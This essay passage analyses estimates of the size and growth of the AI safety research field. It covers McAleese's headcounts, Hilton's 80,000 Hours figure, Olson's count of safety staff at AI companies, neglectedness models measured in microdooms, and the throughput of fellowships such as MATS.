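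At the suggestion of a reader called puffymist, McAleese replaced Price's law with Lotka's law. Alfred Lotka derived it in 1926 by counting the authors under the letters A and B in a ten-year index of *Chemical Abstracts*, as *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) recounts. In McAleese's notation,

$$Y=\frac{C}{X^n},$$

where $Y$ is the number of researchers who have published $X$ articles, $C$ is the number who have published one, and $n$ is usually about 2. A higher $n$ means fewer prolific authors. With $n=2$, there are 25 authors with two articles for every 100 with one.

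McAleese found that $n=2.3$ and $C=80$ best fitted six months of posts on the Alignment Forum. For AI research in general, *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) found $n=2.84$. The forum therefore seems to have relatively more authors who publish repeatedly, although a forum post usually takes less work than a paper.

To get the total number of posts, McAleese multiplied the number of authors at each level by the number of posts they had written, and added up the results. The 80 people with one post contribute 80, the 16 with two contribute 32, the six with three contribute 18, and so on. In general,

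$$\text{total posts}=\sum_X X\cdot\frac{C}{X^n}=C\sum_X X^{1-n}.$$

He found that doubling $C$ doubles the total, and concluded that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. But this proportionality is built into the formula. If $n$ and the highest number of posts per author stay fixed, so does the sum on the right, and the total can change only in proportion to $C$. This amounts to assuming that new researchers will be as productive as the existing ones. They might publish less because they have less experience or too few mentors, or more because they have better tools, and Lotka's law can't be used to predict which.

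The evidence from before 2022 doesn't show output growing in proportion to headcount. A comment under McAleese's 2022 post cites *Understanding AI alignment research*, which found that the number of new Alignment Forum posts and preprints rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 a year in 2022, at least a twentyfold increase. The number of researchers rose about ninefold if one compares Todd's 30 with McAleese's 277, and less than fourfold under either of McAleese's rules. Forum posts grew much faster than preprints, so some of the increase probably came from researchers publishing short pieces they would once have kept to themselves.

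McAleese expected a fivefold increase in researchers by the end of the decade to bring a fivefold increase in posts and papers, but he didn't assume that progress would increase as much. He thought extra people would help most if they could divide large problems into parts and work on them separately. If quality matters more than quantity, he thought they would help mainly because a larger field should include more talented researchers.

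## Other counts, and what the figures are used for

Benjamin Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours, published in January 2023, and McAleese's first count both give about 400 people. This agreement is only weak confirmation of McAleese's count, because Hilton used McAleese's tables as one of his three inputs, and the other two differ by almost a factor of three on technical research.

### How 80,000 Hours arrived at 400

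Hilton estimated the number of FTEs working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. He left out people still training for such work, engineers whose systems safety researchers might use, and anyone whose work on other AI harms might help indirectly. His 90% interval for the total is 200 to 1,000. The table shows his inputs, with their 90% intervals in brackets.

| Input | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs | Sum |
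|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Method adapted from Gavin Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese's 2022 tables, slightly recategorized | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

To get the geometric mean, Hilton multiplied the three estimates and took the cube root. For technical work this is

$$\sqrt[3]{196\times 580\times 267}\approx 312.$$

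An ordinary average would have given a total of about 458, because the one high figure would have counted for more. Combining the other two rows in Hilton's way, without McAleese's, gives about 460.

That is fairly close to 400, but only because 347 and 680 happen to fall on either side of it. The AI Watch and McAleese totals also almost match by luck, because Hilton's count from AI Watch had 71 fewer technical people and 70 more in governance than McAleese's.

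The middle row includes academia. Hilton took Leech's figures for the share of academic computer science that is relevant, adjusted them to his own definition, and made a similar guess for other departments. A small percentage of a very large discipline is hard to guess, as the upper bound of 1,848 shows. Still, the row is an early attempt to count the academics whom the CHAI researcher later said McAleese had missed, and its estimate for technical research is about twice McAleese's.

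Hilton spent about two days on the estimate of 400. The organization's previous figure, 300, had taken three or four hours, and he said the increase reflected a better estimate, not growth in the field. He also doubted that the difference mattered to anyone choosing a career, since a field of 400 is about as neglected as a field of 300.

Hilton separately estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff, though the 90% interval runs from 2 to 2,357. Including them would bring the 2022 total to about 1,200, more than McAleese counted in 2025. McAleese's 2025 tables include some organizations, such as MATS and Constellation, where much of the work is supporting other researchers. Comparing Hilton's 400 with McAleese's 1,100 therefore probably overstates the field's growth.

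### A few thousand, a few hundred or almost nobody

Zershaaneh Qureshi's *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, which 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, cites the count of 1,100 as a possible undercount. It estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

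The reason given is that McAleese included only organizations that call their work AI safety. That isn't quite right, since his tables include Google DeepMind and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Qureshi doesn't break down the few thousand, and the article's long list of risks includes small groups using AI to seize power, AI-assisted bioweapons, great-power war and the welfare of AI systems. A philosopher studying whether AI systems can suffer could belong in this total but not in McAleese's.

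Parmy Olson's March 2026 column covers only staff at AI companies. According to Mentat, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. This figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with Olson's own remark that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. She calls her count "a rough estimate". McAleese's technical table lists 85 people at the first three companies and none at xAI.

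Most of the gap seems to come from OpenAI. Mentat gives about 200 safety staff there and two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 for DeepMind and Anthropic together. McAleese has 70 for those two and 15 for OpenAI. The newer figure is about two and a half times his at DeepMind and Anthropic, but 13 times his at OpenAI. General explanations such as recent hiring are unlikely to account fully for such an uneven difference. The OpenAI figure may include policy staff or people who handle abuse of its products, since Mentat found no definition of a safety role. Replacing all of McAleese's technical and non-technical staff at these companies with Olson's 373 would raise his total to nearly 1,400.

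The 3.4% is also a poor guide to the balance between safety and capabilities work, because many of the other employees don't build models. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's. If 30% of the 11,000 employees worked in such jobs, safety staff would be 4.8% of the remaining employees.

A much narrower definition led to an argument on LessWrong in June 2026. In *PSA*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett said that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered academics and independent researchers, and probably a newly announced group called Sequent. They classed most other safety work, including evaluations and policy, as indirect. In a later edit, they called their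 original title unnecessarily provocative and said they weren't confident about where to draw the line.

One commenter estimated that a few hundred people were doing "direct alignment work", including research on how to supervise models on tasks that humans can't easily check, how training generalizes, and what happens inside models. The commenter expected many lessons from current systems to remain useful for more powerful ones. Another reader asked why the list included DeepMind's research on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, but not similar work elsewhere.

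Both figures fit McAleese's 2025 table. The active organizations he labels as agent foundations or theoretical research have 12 FTEs, or 2% of the technical total. Interpretability and language-model safety together have 204, and adding part of the miscellaneous category would bring that to a few hundred. The disagreement is about whether methods developed on today's models will work on superintelligent ones, which a more accurate count of researchers can't settle.

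### Neglectedness

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that alignment was badly understaffed. He compared the figure of 300 alignment researchers with at least 100,000 machine-learning researchers, a ratio of about 1 to 300. The 100,000 figure was his guess, based partly on the 30,000 people who attended a single machine-learning conference in 2021.

The two groups in this ratio are defined by very different criteria. The 300 includes only people working on reducing existential risk, but the 100,000 could include someone who uses machine learning to read X-rays. Aschenbrenner's figures for OpenAI are a closer comparison, with about seven of the company's roughly 400 people on its scalable alignment team, or 1 in 57. But his main complaint was that very little of the research had a plausible chance of solving the central problem within five years.

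Qureshi compares AI risk with other causes, noting that the Nature Conservancy alone has 3,000 to 4,000 employees and the World Health Organization has over 8,000. A reader of McAleese's 2025 post compared it with the 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in the United Kingdom in 2023, and someone replied that those aren't research jobs. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the staff of a conservation charity. These comparisons show that few people work on AI risk, but not how much one more person would achieve. 80,000 Hours notes that factory farming may be even more neglected, but ranks AI higher because of the scale of the risk.

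A model posted on the EA Forum tries to put a number on the value of one more person. Its unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The model assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points and that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the field adds the same amount of safety. One extra career then averts 49 microdooms in a field of about 350. A formula that comes within one microdoom of this result is

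$$\Delta(n)\approx\frac{0.20}{n\,\ln(100{,}000)},$$

where $n$ is the current size of the field. This is the inverse proportion from McAleese's 2022 premise. With his 1,100 people, one more career averts about 16 microdooms. With 3,000, as a reading of "a few thousand", it averts about 6.

The model's author concluded that one more professional averts at least one microdoom. Under the formula, this is true until the field has about 17,000 people, which is more than any of the headcounts above. The conclusion depends more on the assumed 20-point reduction than on the headcount. Nobody has measured that reduction, and if the assumed figure were 20 times too large, one more professional in a field of 1,100 would avert less than one microdoom.

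The logarithmic curve also implies, oddly, that the first 350 people have already achieved half of what 100,000 could. The same post offers a linear alternative, in which growth from 350 to 10,000 people reduces the risk by 10 percentage points. Each career then reduces the risk by about 10 microdooms, whether the person is the 400th to join or the 4,000th. A reader who accepts this version has little reason to care how many people are already in the field.

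A reader who accepts diminishing returns has to decide which part of the field to count. Someone considering theoretical alignment could count only the 12 people McAleese places in that area or all 604, and the formula would make their contribution about 50 times larger with the smaller count. But an area can be small because experienced researchers considered it and chose to work on something else.

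### Field-building

Ryan Kidd of MATS argued in November 2025 that the field needed more founders and more people to run training programmes. He wrote that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year and applications from mentors 2.2-fold, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. He didn't explain the last figure. It probably comes from McAleese, since Kidd's post links to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which reports similar growth rates for technical research. If so, it depends on the constant-size rule.

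Kidd wanted to make the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Growth of 25% a year would make it six times larger in that time. A tenfold increase requires 33% a year, near the top of the range that McAleese's two counts support, and a hundredfold increase requires 78%.

The gap between 1.8 and 1.25 is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it looks. People submit new applications each year, often to several programmes, whereas the size of the field includes everyone who joined earlier and stayed. Annual hires would be a better comparison, and they could be rising quickly even while the total grows by 25%.

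One projection is that AI safety research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times McAleese's total for technical researchers. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If the same were true of all the fellowships, at least 1,600 people would enter the field in a year, whereas 25% annual growth would add about 150 to McAleese's technical total.

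These figures can't all describe the same thing. MATS is unusually selective and may place more of its alumni than other programmes do. Some people attend two or three fellowships, and an alumnus who starts a doctorate or joins a company's product team may count as working on safety without appearing in McAleese's tables. Most of the 2026 graduates may also fail to find jobs in the field, because hiring managers have been asking for senior researchers who need little supervision, and most fellows are junior.

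A larger headcount would not show that the fellowships had worked. Some of their graduates would have entered the field anyway, and some of the field's growth had other causes, such as governments setting up AI institutes. The count also includes staff at training organizations such as MATS, so a funder who pays for more training staff raises the count before any trainee has found work.

To estimate a programme's effect, someone would need to compare how many of its accepted and narrowly rejected applicants were working on safety a few years later. The most selective fellowships have thousands of applicants per round, so there should be plenty of narrowly rejected applicants to study.

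An FTE count also doesn't measure quality. A new graduate and a researcher who can supervise ten others each count as one FTE. This is a particular problem for Kidd's argument, because he thinks founders matter for the people they recruit and train. A founder whose organization succeeds will eventually affect the count, but a programme that produced five excellent research managers would look worse than one that produced 50 people who had no useful work to do.

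### Is safety growing more slowly than capabilities?

The reader who suggested that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, against 21% for technical safety, based the guess partly on the number of machine-learning papers, which had roughly doubled every two years (about 41% a year). The reader also noted that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size. Both are imperfect measures of growth in the number of researchers, because researchers can start publishing more, and company staff include salespeople, as Epoch AI found in the job advertisements.

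If the guess is right, the imbalance grows slowly. With capabilities growing by 35% a year and safety by 21%, the ratio of capabilities to safety doubles in a little over six years. But the two counts are compatible with safety growing by up to about 35% a year, in which case the ratio might not be changing.

The gap could be wider inside the leading companies. Kidd estimated their growth at two- to threefold a year, and Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff in 2026. A safety team there would have to grow at the same rate to keep its share of the staff. McAleese's tables don't help much here, because his estimate for OpenAI's technical staff was lower in the second count than in the first, even though the company was expanding.

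### How many people would be enough?

After Hilton published his estimate, a reader complained that it was impossible to tell whether 80,000 Hours wanted the number to grow from 400 to 500 or to 500,000. Someone replied that a few thousand FTEs seemed like the minimum, judging by similar problems in the past.

McAleese made the same argument in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He began with two extremes: the Apollo programme, which involved about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which involved one, Isaac Newton. He then chose projects he thought were more comparable because they were recent, technical and focused on a specific challenge. He produced the figures using ChatGPT with web search.

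| Project | Researchers or engineers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | about 2,000 | about 3,000 in manufacturing and logistics |
| Human Genome Project | about 3,000 | – |
| ITER fusion experiment | about 2,000 | about 3,000 |
| CERN and the Large Hadron Collider | about 3,000 on site | about 15,000 collaborators worldwide |

He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The examples support that, but they are a favourable selection. The people sequencing the genome knew what a finished genome would look like, and about 20 major centres shared the work. AI safety researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, as the argument over *PSA* shows, and they are spread over more than 60 organizations with different plans. ITER has been under way since 2006 and has made progress, but it is still unfinished,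 so it hardly shows that a few thousand people are enough to solve such a problem.

The comparison is mainly with technical researchers, of whom McAleese counted 604. That number would reach 3,000 in early 2034 at 21% growth a year, or in 2031 at 33%. Qureshi thinks the wider field already has a few thousand people but considers this far too few. Qureshi also expects AI systems to take over much of AI research, which would make the number of human researchers a worse measure of how much research gets done.

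A reader replied to McAleese that a few thousand people might be enough, but that having too few would be a much worse mistake than having too many. This argument is persuasive if the choice is between wasting some salaries and failing to prevent a catastrophe. But it doesn't give a target, and extra people also take up the time of the senior researchers who supervise them. The same reader thought the field could use its existing resources much faster. With thousands of fellows graduating in 2026, how fast organizations can hire and supervise people may matter more than how many want to join.
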